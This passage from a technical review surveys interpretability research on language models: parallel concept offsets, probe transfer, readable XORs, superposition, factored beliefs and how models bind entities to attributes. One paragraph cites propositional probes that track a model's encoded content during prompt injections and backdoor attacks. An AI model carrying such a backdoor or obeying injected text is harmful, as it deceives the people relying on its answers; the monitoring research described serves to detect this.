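Parallelism alone also doesn't determine how often a model infers. Applying GeoStruct to the higher layers raised their PS to about 0.87, while fine-tuning on the task gave an average PS of 0.638 across all layers. Yet fine-tuning produced inference in far more sessions. The comparison is rough because the two PS values come from different sets of layers.

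Three tests could separate these explanations. Training with the same loss but shuffled context labels would show how much the labels contribute, and training a plain context classifier on the activations would show whether readable context is enough. Without training, one could replace the context component of an activation with that of the other context and check whether the model reverses its answers to all four words.

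The paper is a preprint with some figure numbers missing. The open models it tests date from 2024. Larger models infer more often, so current models may infer in nearly every session, and separating their successes from their failures would then require a harder task.

### Concept offsets across prompts

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, used PS to test whether the offset between two concepts keeps its direction when the examples in the prompt change. They gave LLaMA3-70B descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and asked for the matching word, in this case "moon". Each prompt began with examples of other descriptions and their words.

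PS relative to the representations formed after 120 examples was 0.840 with one example and 0.974 with 24. Accuracy rose from 79.5 to 89.5 per cent over the same range, and further examples brought only small gains. The correlation between the tables of similarities among all the concepts also rose, from 0.800 to 0.970.

These scores are close to the PS of 0.95 to 0.97 for word identity in reversal learning. In both cases the offset is between two things named or described in the input, and the surrounding text changes little about them. The examples before the description of the moon contain no information about the moon, so there is no reason to expect a large interaction term. The PS was about 0.5 in a harder test, where the context reverses the right answer.

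Shared offsets between concepts also don't imply that each prompt shifts all concepts by the same vector. If the shift is small, the interaction between prompt and concept can be as large as the shift and still be negligible next to the difference between "moon" and "hammer". In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) start from the neglected question of how context changes concepts, and argue against treating concepts as stationary objects.

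### Probes on held-out content

Most other studies of transfer hold out a topic, a dataset or an object rather than one cell of a planned design. This is a practical version of CCGP, but datasets differ in many ways at once, so when transfer fails, we can't tell which attribute interacts with the concept. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) comes closest to a controlled design. It trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B activations to distinguish creative from uncreative uses for three objects, such as a brick, a stapler and a paperclip, and tested them on a fourth, such as a bowl. Accuracy stayed reasonable but was consistently lower than for probes trained and tested on the same object. A direction shared by the objects, plus an interaction with each object, would produce this result.

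How well a truth probe transfers depends on the task it was trained on. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, a probe trained on one set of arithmetic statements separated true from false factual statements with an AUROC of 0.96 at layer 25, while a probe trained on another arithmetic set transferred only weakly. Instructing the model to judge whether a statement is correct improved the transfer from arithmetic to facts. The prompt changes how well the directions agree, so a score measured with one prompt may not hold for another.

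*Rule vs.Consequence* (2026) shows that wording shared across examples can produce a direction that looks like an abstract concept. Its probes distinguish rule-based from consequence-based framings of moral questions. Probes trained on three of the four sources reached at least 0.90 accuracy on the held-out source in three of four cases. The probe failed in the fourth case, where both framings begin with the same phrase, although its direction had a cosine of 0.835 with the direction trained on all four sources. These cosines ranged from 0.731 to 0.900, but they are weak evidence of stability because the probe trained on all four sources shares three of them with each held-out probe.

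The researchers then rewrote the questions to remove the wording of the training templates. Two classifiers that counted words and phrases fell from perfect scores on the original questions to chance (0.500 and 0.438). The activation probe scored 0.594, below the 0.750 scored by a hand-written list of keywords. Testing on a held-out source can't reveal a shortcut that all the sources share.

*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) found a change across layers similar to the one in Zeng and Wang. It trained probes for the direction of a causal relation in Qwen2.5-7B. One dataset contains causal stories in everyday words, and the other contains causal stories in nonsense words. In early and middle layers, the probe's direction depended on the story's words. By layer 24 of 28, it worked across both datasets. This suggests that later layers separate a relation from the things it relates, much as the higher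 layers in the reversal task separate the context from the word.

The trend with model size is less certain. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (2025) tested probes on emotions left out of their training and found that activations in smaller models overlapped heavily, while larger models represented the concept more linearly. In the reversal task, CCGP and PS for context after the word also tended to rise with size, but neither trend was significant across 11 models (P = 0.12 and 0.23). Larger models are also trained on more data, so neither result isolates the effect of having more coordinates.

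*Everyone Was Right* (2026) measures the interaction term directly by dividing the variation among activations into shares for the individual item, its grammatical class and the interaction between the two. For part of speech in the deepest layer of three small language models, class accounted for 5 to 7 per cent of the variation and the interaction for 10 to 12 per cent. If these shares are free of noise, class offsets for different items have an average cosine of roughly 0.3 to 0.45. The shares hardly changed when the researchers standardized the coordinates, so rogue dimensions don't explain them.

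Two other methods from neuroscience measure how easily categories can be separated, not whether their offsets are parallel. Manifold capacity, which *The Geometry of Prompting* (2025) applies to language models, is the number of classes divided by the number of randomly chosen dimensions needed to separate one class from the rest. *Neural Representational Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models* uses a theory developed for vision to relate the geometry of LLaMa-3-8B's layers to how well a classifier learns a category from a few examples.

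## Whether language models also carry mixed codes

In the reversal task, the correct response is the XOR of the hidden context and the pair that the word belongs to. A model chooses between "left" and "right" by comparing the dot products of its last activation with the output vectors for those two words, which works like a linear probe for the response. Any model that answers correctly must therefore make at least one combination of attributes, this XOR, linearly readable from its last activation.

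The finding from monkeys is broader, because linear probes averaged about 0.88 over all 35 balanced groupings of the eight conditions, most of which have no use in the task. It is harder to establish whether language models also make combinations readable when their training doesn't call for them.

### Why a few averages can always be separated

In a space with at least n − 1 dimensions, a hyperplane can split n points in any way, as long as they don't all fit into a flat space of fewer than n − 1 dimensions. If each point x has a label y of +1 or −1, some weights w and threshold t satisfy w·x − t = y for every point, because this gives n independent equations with at least n unknowns. With one dimension fewer, the argument fails. For example, any four points in a plane have at least one split that no straight line can make.

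Eight condition averages from a model with 4,096 coordinates will practically always meet this requirement, so probes can separate all 35 balanced dichotomies even if the underlying code is perfectly factorized. The true averages of such a code are the corners of a box, but averages over a limited number of inputs have small errors that push the points out of the box's three dimensions. A probe with large enough weights can use these errors to separate the conditions.

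Testing the probe on new inputs removes this artefact, because the errors don't repeat, but an accuracy of one half is still too low a baseline. In a parallelogram without noise, a probe for "s or c" classifies three of the four XOR points correctly, which is 75 per cent. With the eight corners of a box, there are 35 balanced dichotomies. The best probe classifies all eight corners correctly for seven of them, seven corners for 24, and six corners for the other four. The mean accuracy over all balanced dichotomies, called the shattering dimensionality, could therefore in principle be 31/35, or about 0.89, for a code without any interaction terms. How close a real probe gets depends on the noise and the training method, so a fair test needs a factorized code with matching noise as its baseline, like the one Bernardi and colleagues simulated.

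### XORs with no apparent use

The best-known test on a language model is a LessWrong post by Sam Marks (2024), *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*. Marks set out to refute Rohin Shah's claim that models that linearly represent two features will often linearly represent their XOR too. He paired 1,500 statements about which country a city is in with their negations, then put "Alice:" in front of both statements in half of the pairs and "Bob:" in front of both in the rest. Every input then has three binary attributes: the speaker, whether it contains "not", and whether it is true.

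Marks recorded the residual stream of LLaMA-2-13B at layer 14, on the full stop that ends each statement. He trained linear probes on 80 per cent of the statements and tested them on the rest. The training set had about 2,400 activations with 5,120 coordinates each, so a probe could have fitted even random labels. Only the test accuracy is therefore informative. The probes for XORs were perfect or nearly perfect on the test statements, even for the XOR of speaker and negation, which has no natural meaning that a model would need for predicting text.

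In a second version, Marks subtracted the mean of the negated statements from the negated ones and the mean of the plain statements from the plain ones. With s for the speaker and c for negation, this removes m + c·b from the four-point formula and leaves s·a + sc·d. If d were zero, Alice's plain and negated statements would now have the same average despite their opposite XOR labels, and a probe could do no better than chance. In the experiment, a probe could still read the XOR. This test is stricter than the original, in which a probe could reach 75 per cent accuracy on a factorized code.

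He also shuffled the weights within each of the model's parameters, which destroys what the model learned but keeps their overall statistics. Probes could still identify the speaker and the negation, since each word still has its own fixed vector, but the probe for their XOR did not exceed 75 per cent accuracy. So the XOR doesn't come from the architecture alone. One commenter objected that this control shows little, because nobody would expect a scrambled network to have representations useful for many tasks.

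Some probes scored well below one half, which led other readers to question the data. Marks attributed the low scores to the small, balanced pool of statements. If ten statements mention India and five are true, a training set with four of the true ones and three of the false ones leaves one true and two false for testing. A probe that has learned "India means true" will then do worse than chance. He added an experiment with 10,000 inputs of random text to check that larger datasets avoid the problem. Memorization doesn't explain the high XOR scores, because a statement and its negation have opposite labels for the XOR of speaker and negation, so a probe that memorized cities would be wrong about the partner of a statement it had seen.

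Two replies reported weaker results. One commenter put "Alice" or "Bob" before 100,000 Amazon reviews and probed a different, unnamed model for the XOR of speaker and sentiment. Probes for speaker and sentiment were each more than 90 per cent accurate, but the XOR probe reached 75 per cent at most, no more than a factorized code allows. Another commenter found that XOR probes on Pythia-70m, a very small model, exceeded 75 per cent only in the last layer and only at training step 16,000. The evidence therefore supports readable XORs for short, uniform sentences in one 13-billion-parameter model, but how far they extend to longer and more varied text is unclear.

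### How unneeded combinations can arise

Most of these results fit the explanation that the network computes each feature slightly differently when another feature is present. Attention heads can cause this because the softmax makes tokens compete for a fixed total of attention, so a head that brings in both the speaker and the negation brings in less of each when both are present. Feed-forward neurons can also cause it, because a neuron that both features drive responds less than proportionally when it saturates. In either case, the vector for the speaker changes a little with negation, and this change is the interaction term d.

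A commenter tested a version of this idea on random vectors of +1s and −1s, passed through ten untrained layers with skip connections. The XOR of two inputs was not readable when each input appeared once, but it became readable when the vector contained many copies of each. Real text is redundant in a similar way, since many coordinates and tokens carry the same information. Others suggested that XORs are a by-product of useful computations. A layer that computes "both s and c" also makes the XOR available, because s + c − 2·(both) is 1 when exactly one of the two is present and 0 otherwise.

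A set of n features has about 2ⁿ possible XORs, counting those of any number of features. One commenter proved that a linear readout of all of them needs at least about 2^(n/2) coordinates, whatever function computes the representation. With 5,120 coordinates, this caps n at 24. A language model evidently represents far more features than that, so it can make only a small selection of the combinations linearly readable. Shah's side of the discussion expected XORs of two features to be common and those of three or more to be increasingly rare, but nobody in the discussion measured this.

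### The worry about probes

If the interaction terms were as long as the attribute vectors, a probe trained in one context would be useless in another, as in the third row of the first table in this reference. Marks found that probes usually transfer better than that. In LLaMA-2-13B, a truth probe trained on Alice's statements worked on Bob's. It transferred less well from plain to negated statements, which matches the later results on truth directions. The XORs also accounted for much less of the variance than the attributes did. Negation lay along the first principal component and the speaker along the third, while their XOR was visible only from the sixth component onwards.

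But many small interaction terms can add up. Suppose s has a vector of length 10 and interacts with 100 other attributes, each time with a term of length 1, all at right angles. Within any one context, the offset for s includes all 100 terms, each with a plus or minus sign. If f of the other attributes change between training and testing, the cosine between the two offsets is

(100 + 100 − 2f) / 200 = 1 − f/100

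With ten changes the cosine is 0.9, with 50 it is 0.5, and with all 100 it is 0. This would make probes lose accuracy gradually as the test data become less like the training data, which is the usual pattern. It also means that an attribute can change a probe's direction even if it is constant in the training data, and therefore uncorrelated with the label there. The remedy is to vary as many attributes as possible in training.

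Readable XORs also make it harder to tell what a successful probe has detected. Researchers have looked for truth directions using film reviews followed by a sentence such as "The sentiment of this review is positive". Such a sentence is true when its label matches the review's tone, so its truth is a combination of two simple attributes. Marks points out that a probe could be accurate on a small model because the model encodes something like "contains 'great' XOR contains 'positive'", even if the model does not evaluate whether the sentence is true.

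### Mixed selectivity, polysemantic neurons and superposition

Nonlinear mixed selectivity, polysemanticity and superposition are different properties, though readers who know one of the terms often assume that it implies the others. Rigotti and colleagues' nonlinear mixed selectivity means that a neuron's response depends on a combination of variables. A polysemantic neuron responds to several features, however it combines them. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition by the directions of the features rather than by the neurons. Under this definition, the directions overlap, but a single decoder of a given type can still recover each feature to a given accuracy.

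Small examples show that these properties can occur separately:

| Code | Polysemantic neurons | Superposition | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two neurons with the values s + c and s − c | Yes | No | No |
| Three features as arrows 120 degrees apart in a plane, added together | Yes | Yes | No |
| Three neurons with the values s, c and XOR | No | No | Yes |

In the first code, the directions of s and c are at right angles, and a rotation would give each its own neuron. The second code is factorized because turning on a feature always adds the same vector. These vectors are not at right angles, so reading one feature with a dot product also picks up part of the others (each one that is on contributes −½ if the vectors have length 1). In the third code, the last neuron has nonlinear mixed selectivity, but it responds to only one feature if we count the XOR as a feature.

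A mixed code lets a linear probe read out more classifications, while superposition makes linear readout harder. Shi and colleagues consider two features that share one dimension and are rarely active together. If one feature pushes the coordinate up and the other pushes it down, a decoder that keeps only positive values can recover each almost perfectly as they become rarer, whereas the best linear decoder leaves half the variance unexplained. More generally, a linear map can recover any k simultaneously active features only if the layer's width grows nearly as fast as k². Nonlinear decoders that exploit the features' rarity need a width proportional to k, up to a logarithmic factor.

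Superposition can still cause interaction terms indirectly. When a layer computes many features with shared neurons, each feature's output depends slightly on which others are active. This is the explanation given above for the XORs in LLaMA-2. Polysemantic neurons in a language model are therefore not evidence of a cortex-like mixed code, and a readable XOR doesn't imply that the model has run out of dimensions.

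### When networks learn joint codes

Training can favour interaction terms even when a simpler solution exists. In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) studied networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise. For any one input, each unit is either on or off, so the network is linear. They could therefore replace the network with a set of linear pathways that switch on for particular inputs, and compute how fast each set of pathways learns.

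In one task, the first two inputs had an XOR structure, and the two classes were also a distance 2Δ apart along a third input. The third input alone was therefore enough to solve the task whenever Δ was above zero. One solution used only that input, with one pathway for each class. Another used four pathways, one for each example. A network with 128 hidden units behaved like whichever solution was learned faster, which was the two-pathway one for Δ above √(2/3) ≈ 0.82 and the four-pathway one below it. For Δ between 0 and 0.82, the trained network drew a nonlinear boundary even though a linear one would have worked.

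In a second task, the network received an object and one of three contexts, and had to output some properties that hold in every context and others that hold in only one. The pathways for the context-specific properties were each on in two of the three contexts, rather than just one. They produced outputs for all three, and other pathways cancelled the errors. Jarvis and colleagues call this structured mixed selectivity. A pathway that is active in more contexts reduces the error sooner because it learns from more examples. More contexts and more layers strengthened the tendency. The results show that gradient descent can prefer mixed codes, but not that it does so in language models, because the networks are small and learn from artificial data.

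### Factored and joint beliefs in transformers

Work on transformers trained on artificial sequences points towards factored codes. Suppose a world with hidden states generates the sequences, and an ideal predictor keeps a probability for each state, given the sequence so far. If the world consists of two independent parts with two states each, with probabilities p and 1 − p for the first and q and 1 − q for the second, the predictor can keep either the four probabilities of the combined states, such as p × q, or only p and q.

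Write s = 2p − 1 and c = 2q − 1, so that both run from −1 to +1. The probability that both parts are in their first state is then

p × q = (1 + s + c + sc) / 4

and the other three probabilities differ only in the signs. The joint code is thus a case of the four-point formula in which a, b and d have the same length and are at right angles. The offsets for s in the two contexts have a cosine of 0, and the XOR is as readable as s itself. Keeping only p and q gives a cosine of 1 and no readable XOR.

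*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai and colleagues, 2026) gives the general dimension counts. The joint code needs as many dimensions as the product of the parts' numbers of states. The factored code needs one dimension fewer than the number of states for each part, added up over the parts, because each part's probabilities add up to 1.

| Independent parts | Joint code | Factored code |
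|---|---|---|
| 2 parts with 2 states each | 4 | 2 |
| 5 parts with 3 states each | 243 | 10 |
| 10 parts with 2 states each | 1,024 | 10 |

As long as the parts are independent given the text, a linear map converts the joint code into the factored one without losing information. The Factored World Hypothesis, named by Shai and colleagues, is the idea that transformers represent the parts in separate, orthogonal subspaces.

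Parts can influence each other and still allow a factored code. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) studies two agents that respond to each other's outputs. It proves that a predictor's beliefs about the agents stay independent if they start out independent, because the agents affect each other only through outputs that the predictor also sees. In transformers trained on such exchanges, beliefs about the two agents appeared as separate linear representations.

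Factoring loses information when the text links the parts. If a story establishes that Anna and Ben live in the same city, either Paris or Rome, each person has a probability of one half of living in each city. A factored code would store only these probabilities and lose the interaction term, which is the fact that the cities match. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* uses a related criterion for single features. A multidimensional feature is irreducible if it cannot be split into lower-dimensional parts that are independent of each other or never occur together. The circle of weekdays is irreducible because each of its two coordinates constrains the other.

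These results are compatible with those for ReLU networks because the data differ. A predictor can handle independent parts without storing their combinations, but it needs the combinations for properties that depend on context. Ordinary text contains both cases, so theory suggests that a language model has a factorized code for some pairs of attributes and a mixed code for others. The XOR of speaker and negation in LLaMA-2-13B fits neither case well, unless it is a side effect of other computations.

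### No shattering dimensionality for a language model

No published study appears to report the shattering dimensionality of a language model. Zeng and Wang came closest by decoding all 35 balanced dichotomies and comparing the accuracies with null distributions. But their analysis concentrates on four named dichotomies (context, response, reward and word pair), and they use decoding mainly to check whether the information is readable at all.

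Averaging their 35 accuracies would not settle the question either, because a high average could come from the words alone. Their eight conditions are four words in two contexts. Four unrelated words occupy three dimensions, so even if an activation is just a word vector plus a context vector, 16 of the 35 dichotomies can be separated exactly, compared with seven for three binary attributes. The other 19, which include the response, can reveal interactions between word and context.

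Other measurements fill part of the gap. Marks's probes test particular combinations directly, but only a few of them. The variance shares in *Everyone Was Right* show how large an interaction is, but not whether a probe can use it. *Neural Representational Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models* covers only meaningful concepts, so it provides little evidence about arbitrary groupings.

A direct test would be fairly easy. It needs three unrelated binary attributes, such as speaker, negation and language, with many different sentences for each of the eight combinations. One would train probes for all 35 dichotomies and test them on sentences about new subjects. For the baseline, one would estimate the interaction terms from the training sentences and subtract them from every activation, keeping the real scatter between sentences, then train the probes again. Running the same test on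 the model with shuffled weights would show how much of any difference depends on what the model learned.

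## How language models bind entities to attributes

To understand a text about two people, a language model must keep track of which facts belong to which person. After reading that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, it should answer "Bangkok" when asked where Bob lives. If the model only added up one vector for each name and country, it could not answer the question, because the sum Alice + France + Bob + Thailand would be the same if Alice lived in Thailand and Bob in France. Psychologists call this the binding problem. It also arises in vision, where people easily tell a red square and a blue circle from a blue square and a red circle.

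An interaction term for every combination of name and country would solve the problem, but 500 names and 200 countries would require 100,000 terms. A transformer can avoid this because attention gives later tokens access to the activations of earlier ones. When the question mentions Bob, attention has to retrieve information from "Thailand" and not "France", so something in the activation at "Thailand" has to match Bob.

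### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, propose that the match works through a label for each pair, which they call a binding ID:

1. The model gives each entity–attribute pair a label k (0 for the first pair, 1 for the second) that does not depend on the words.
2. The activation at the entity is the entity's own vector plus a vector for the label, f(e) + b(k).
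3. The activation at the attribute is the attribute's own vector plus another vector for the same label, g(a) + b′(k).
4. To answer a question about an entity, the model looks for the attribute whose label matches.

This is a factorized code in which each activation has two attributes, its content and its pair number. It needs 700 content vectors, one for each of the 500 names and 200 countries, plus two label vectors per pair.

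The account predicts factorizability and position independence. Factorizability means that the activations at "France" contain everything about Alice's country that affects the answer. Replacing them with the activations at "Spain" from another text, where Spain is also the first country, should make the model answer as if Alice lived in Spain. Position independence means that the model matches labels rather than positions in the text, so moving the activations to other positions should not change the answers.

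Feng and Steinhardt tested both predictions on LLaMA-30B with two people and two countries. They replaced a token's activations at all layers and left the later context tokens unchanged. The answers changed as factorizability predicts. When they replaced both a name and its country, the model answered questions about the new name with the new country, and gave each country about the same probability when asked about the old name.

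LLaMA models encode positions by rotating the vectors that attention compares, so Feng and Steinhardt could make an activation appear elsewhere in the text without altering it. Exchanging the apparent positions of the two names had almost no effect. A country's score rose slightly and gradually the later it appeared, whoever lived there. They treat this as a bias and correct for it by subtracting each country's median score over all questions.

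### Swapping the labels of two people and two places

If each activation is the sum of a content vector and a label vector, averaging can isolate the difference between two labels. Feng and Steinhardt subtracted the first country's activation from the second's and averaged the result over 500 samples. Each country is as likely to come first as second, so the content vectors nearly cancel, leaving approximately b′(1) − b′(0). The individual label vectors remain unknown, because adding a fixed vector to every content vector and subtracting it from every label vector would leave all the sums unchanged.

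In the following example with invented numbers, the first two coordinates represent content and the third represents the label, which is −1 for the first pair and +1 for the second.

| Token | Activation | After swapping the countries' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | (3, 1, −1) | (3, 1, −1) |
| France | (1, 4, −1) | (1, 4, 1) |
| Bob | (2, 5, 1) | (2, 5, 1) |
| Thailand | (4, 2, 1) | (4, 2, −1) |

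Suppose attention scores each country by multiplying its third coordinate by that of the name in the question. For Alice, France scores 1 and Thailand −1, so the answer is Paris. The difference between the labels is (0, 0, 2). Adding it to France and subtracting it from Thailand gives the last column, where Thailand scores 1 for Alice and France −1. The model should now answer "Bangkok" for Alice and "Paris" for Bob, even though the text has not changed. Swapping the names' labels instead should have the same effect, and swapping both should restore the original answers.

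The results for LLaMA-30B, as the share of answers that agree with the text, fit this prediction closely:

| Intervention | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Swap the countries' labels | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Swap the names' labels | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Swap both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Accuracies near zero mean that the model consistently gave the other person's city. An intervention that only damaged the model would bring accuracy to about one half, the level expected from random guessing. Random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 0.97 or higher.

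One average difference worked for many names and countries, as it would if the offsets between labels were parallel. But the experiment doesn't measure how parallel they are, because the answers would stay the same even if the label vectors varied somewhat with the word, as long as attention still found the right match.

The swap also affects further reasoning. In a harder task, LLaMA-65B had to work out that Elizabeth lives in Paris and then use a list in the question to find which colour the person living in Paris likes. It answered correctly 73 per cent of the time for the first person and 79 per cent for the second. Swapping one set of labels reduced these accuracies to between 24 and 28 per cent, close to the 27 and 21 per cent expected from a complete swap.

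### How widely models use binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model of the Pythia and LLaMA families, and the interventions worked better in larger models. To test whether labels from one task work in another, they used a task with three people and three countries. They removed the label differences from the activations, which reduced accuracy to about chance (0.33), and then added differences estimated from a different task.

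| Source of the added differences | Accuracy on the country task |
|---|---|
| The same task | 0.88 |
| Sentences that list all the names before all the countries | 0.87 |
| Who likes which food | 0.80 |
| Which shape has which colour | 0.71 |
| Short biographies | 0.47 |
| Random vectors | 0.31 |

The sentences that list the names first show that the labels don't just mark words that share a clause, because each name is far from its country. The biographies probably score low because they are several tokens long and the intervention changes the label on only one token of each attribute.

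The labels are also not a fixed set of symbols. In LLaMA-13B, Feng and Steinhardt labelled two entity-attribute pairs with linear combinations of the estimated differences. The model's accuracy was high when the two combinations were far apart and fell to about 50 per cent when they were close together. The model evidently has trouble telling nearby labels apart.

Tulu-13B, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, used a different mechanism in a task that LLaMA-30B could not do. The prompt listed answer options such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive" before a film review and asked for the letter that fits the review. Feng and Steinhardt copied activations from a prompt with the two letters exchanged. Copying only the activations at the end of each option ("ative" and the space after it) was enough to switch the model's answer, although these tokens were identical in both prompts. If the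 model had used binding IDs, this would have had no effect, because the option text and its pair number had not changed. The activation at "ative" must therefore contain the letter itself, which Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding.

Direct binding doesn't require interaction terms either. If one token holds the sum of the vectors for C and Negative, and another holds the sum of the vectors for A and Positive, each sum identifies its pair because the pairs are on different tokens. A sum is ambiguous only when one activation holds several pairs.

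### The labels as a code for order

The first pair always gets the first label, so a label might just be the pair's rank in the text. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, looked for an encoding of rank using lists of seven objects in seven boxes, followed by an unfinished sentence such as "Box Z contains the". They computed the principal components of the activations at the box's name in the unfinished sentence. In the middle layers of Llama-2-7B, one component increased with the box's rank in the list, whatever the box's letter.

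Moving the activation of the first box along this component changed the model's answer. One list starts with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. After one step the model said that Box Z contained the stone, and after two steps the map. After three steps it still said the map, and the fourth step skipped an object. Dai and colleagues explain the repeat and the skip by the continuous scale, on which a step of fixed size can stay within the range of one rank or jump over the next. On average, the object of rank 3 gained most from three steps, and other ranks behaved similarly.

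The component tracks the number of earlier pairs, not the number of earlier tokens. Filler words such as "I will find out that" before the list move every box to a later token without changing its rank, and the component's value was almost uncorrelated with the filler's length. This also reconciles the order code with position independence, because a model can compute the label from the order of the text while reading, and moving the activation afterward doesn't change the label.

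The code also appeared when the text didn't connect the object to the box. Dai and colleagues rewrote the lists so that, for example, the text mentions an apple and then says that Box E is somewhere else. The ranks of objects and boxes along the component correlated strongly, though slightly less than in the original lists. So the component mainly represents order, and an object and a box can have the same rank without belonging together. The swap experiments can't distinguish a label for "belongs to Alice" from a label for "first", because in most of their texts the first person goes with the first country.

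Dai and colleagues also found the order code in other Llama, Qwen1.5 and Pythia models. But they examined only the question, so their study doesn't show how the code gets there from the list. A later study, *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026), reports a subspace for bindings whose overall structure persists when the text is shuffled. Steering in this subspace still changed the models' outputs after shuffling.

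### Reading the bindings as propositions

If related words have matching labels, a researcher can also read out what a model has recorded about a text. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2025) first uses probes to identify the content of each token, such as "Greg", "nurse", "Laura" and "physicist". It then compares the tokens in a binding subspace, where "Greg" is similar to "nurse" but not to "physicist", and combines the matches into propositions such as WorksAs(Greg, nurse).

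The researchers trained the probes on simple English templates, but the probes also worked on the same information rewritten as short stories or translated into Spanish. In three situations where the models' answers contradicted the text (prompt injections, backdoor attacks and gender bias), the propositions the probes decoded still matched it. Feng and colleagues conclude that models often encode a text faithfully but answer unfaithfully. According to the 2024 preprint, the tests used a finite list of predicates and properties, so open-ended text could be much harder.

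### Three signals and twenty pairs

Feng and Steinhardt's experiments had two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used up to 20, in nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They found that models use the pair's rank together with two other signals. To separate the three, they ran a model on two texts:

- In the original, Ann loves ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea, and the question is what Tim loves.
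- In the other, Joe loves ale, Ann pie, Pete jam and Tim tea, and the question is what Ann loves.

They copied the activation of the last token from the other text into the original, at a layer where the model has worked out what to look for but has not yet retrieved it. Each signal then points to a different answer:

| Signal in the copied activation | Answer in the original text |
|---|---|
| Positional: the second pair | jam |
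| Lexical: the pair that contains Ann | ale |
| Reflexive: a pointer to the word "pie" | pie |
| No effect of the copied activation | tea |

The lexical signal requires the activation at the answer to contain the answer's partner, for example "Ann" at the token "ale". This works only if the partner comes earlier in the text, because a token can't attend to later tokens. For the question "Who loves tea?", the answer, Tim, comes before "tea". According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, the token "tea" therefore picks up a pointer to "Tim", and the model retrieves that pointer to answer the question.

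A pointer to "pie" is hard to distinguish from the answer "pie". As a control, the researchers changed the other text so that its answer was "cod", a word missing from the original text. Copying the activation did not make the model say "cod", which suggests that the activation contained a pointer whose target was missing from the original text. Copying the activation one layer later, after retrieval, did make the model say "cod".

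With 20 pairs, the positional signal determined the answer when it pointed to the first or last pairs, but it accounted for only about 20 per cent of the answers when it pointed to the middle. Many of the other answers came from neighbouring pairs. As the number of pairs increased from 3 to 20, the signal became less reliable for the middle pairs, and linear probes distinguished their ranks less well. This fits Feng and Steinhardt's finding that models confuse nearby labels, since labels are probably closer together when more of them lie along the same few directions.

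Gur-Arieh and colleagues then used the three signals to predict the model's probabilities for the 20 possible answers. Their formula adds together a sharp peak for each of the lexical and reflexive signals and a bell curve around the positional signal. The bell curve is wider in the middle of the list. The table compares the formula's predictions with those of simpler versions for Gemma 2 2B, on sentences that each name a person, a kind of music and an instrument. A score of 1 means the predicted and actual probabilities are identical.

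| Signals included | Answer is the first item of its group | Second item | Third item |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| All but the lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| All but the reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Positional only, as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Positional only, as a single pair | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| None (all answers equally likely) | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

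The paper mainly compares its full formula, which averages 0.95, with the older view that position picks out exactly one pair, which averages 0.44. This comparison understates how well position predicts the model's choices, because a prediction that gives one answer all the probability scores worse than no prediction if the model often picks a neighbour. When neighbours are also given some probability, position alone averages about 0.76, and adding the other two signals raises the average to 0.95.

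The intervention also makes the three signals point to different answers, which doesn't happen in ordinary reading. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional signal agree with the lexical or reflexive one, the model consistently gave the answer those two pointed to. The mixture matters more when some signals fail, as happened when the researchers inserted filler sentences between the pairs, up to a total of about 10,000 tokens. The lexical signal weakened, and the positional signal almost disappeared in the first half of the list, except for the first pair. They suggest this may explain why language models often overlook information in the middle of long texts.

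Whether binding is additive is therefore a separate question from whether it encodes order. The swaps show that a label combines with a word's content approximately by addition. The label mostly represents order, which works well when there are only a few pairs. For longer lists, models also rely on signals that identify the partner or the answer itself, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues did not test whether these signals add to the word's content in the same way.

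### Two entities in one activation

In the examples so far, each token's activation had to represent only one pair. *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) tested whether one activation can represent several. Bogdan and Lindsey wrote 10,000 prompts, each describing eight characters with one trait per character, such as patient or brave, and recorded Qwen3-32B's activations at the full stops. Their probe had four linear classifiers for traits, which they call slots. For each character, the probe learned which slot to use at each token.

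One slot specialized in the character currently being described and another in the previous character. The two slots read nearly unrelated directions, with a correlation of 0.11 between their weights. The current character's trait could be decoded almost perfectly, and the previous character's trait could usually be decoded. The traits of most earlier characters were harder to decode, except for the first character's.

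A sum of trait vectors can record which of two characters has which trait if the current and previous characters have separate sets of trait directions. Suppose "tall" is (1, 0, 0, 0) for the current character and (0, 0, 1, 0) for the previous one, while "cool" is (0, 1, 0, 0) for the current character and (0, 0, 0, 1) for the previous one. If Alice, described first, is tall and Bob is cool, the activation at Bob's description is (0, 1, 1, 0). If Alice is cool and Bob is tall, it is (1, 0, 0, 1). Each additional character requires another set of trait directions.

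The model uses its information about the previous character only for some questions. Bogdan and Lindsey copied activations between prompts that differed in who had which trait. When the question was who came after Alice, changing the information about Alice on Bob's tokens affected the answer. When the question was which character is tall, that change had no effect, but changing the activations on Alice's own tokens affected the answer.

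Models also don't seem to collect all the bindings in one place. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-70B using texts in which the contents of seven boxes change, and found that the residual stream at the final token does not encode the state of all the boxes.

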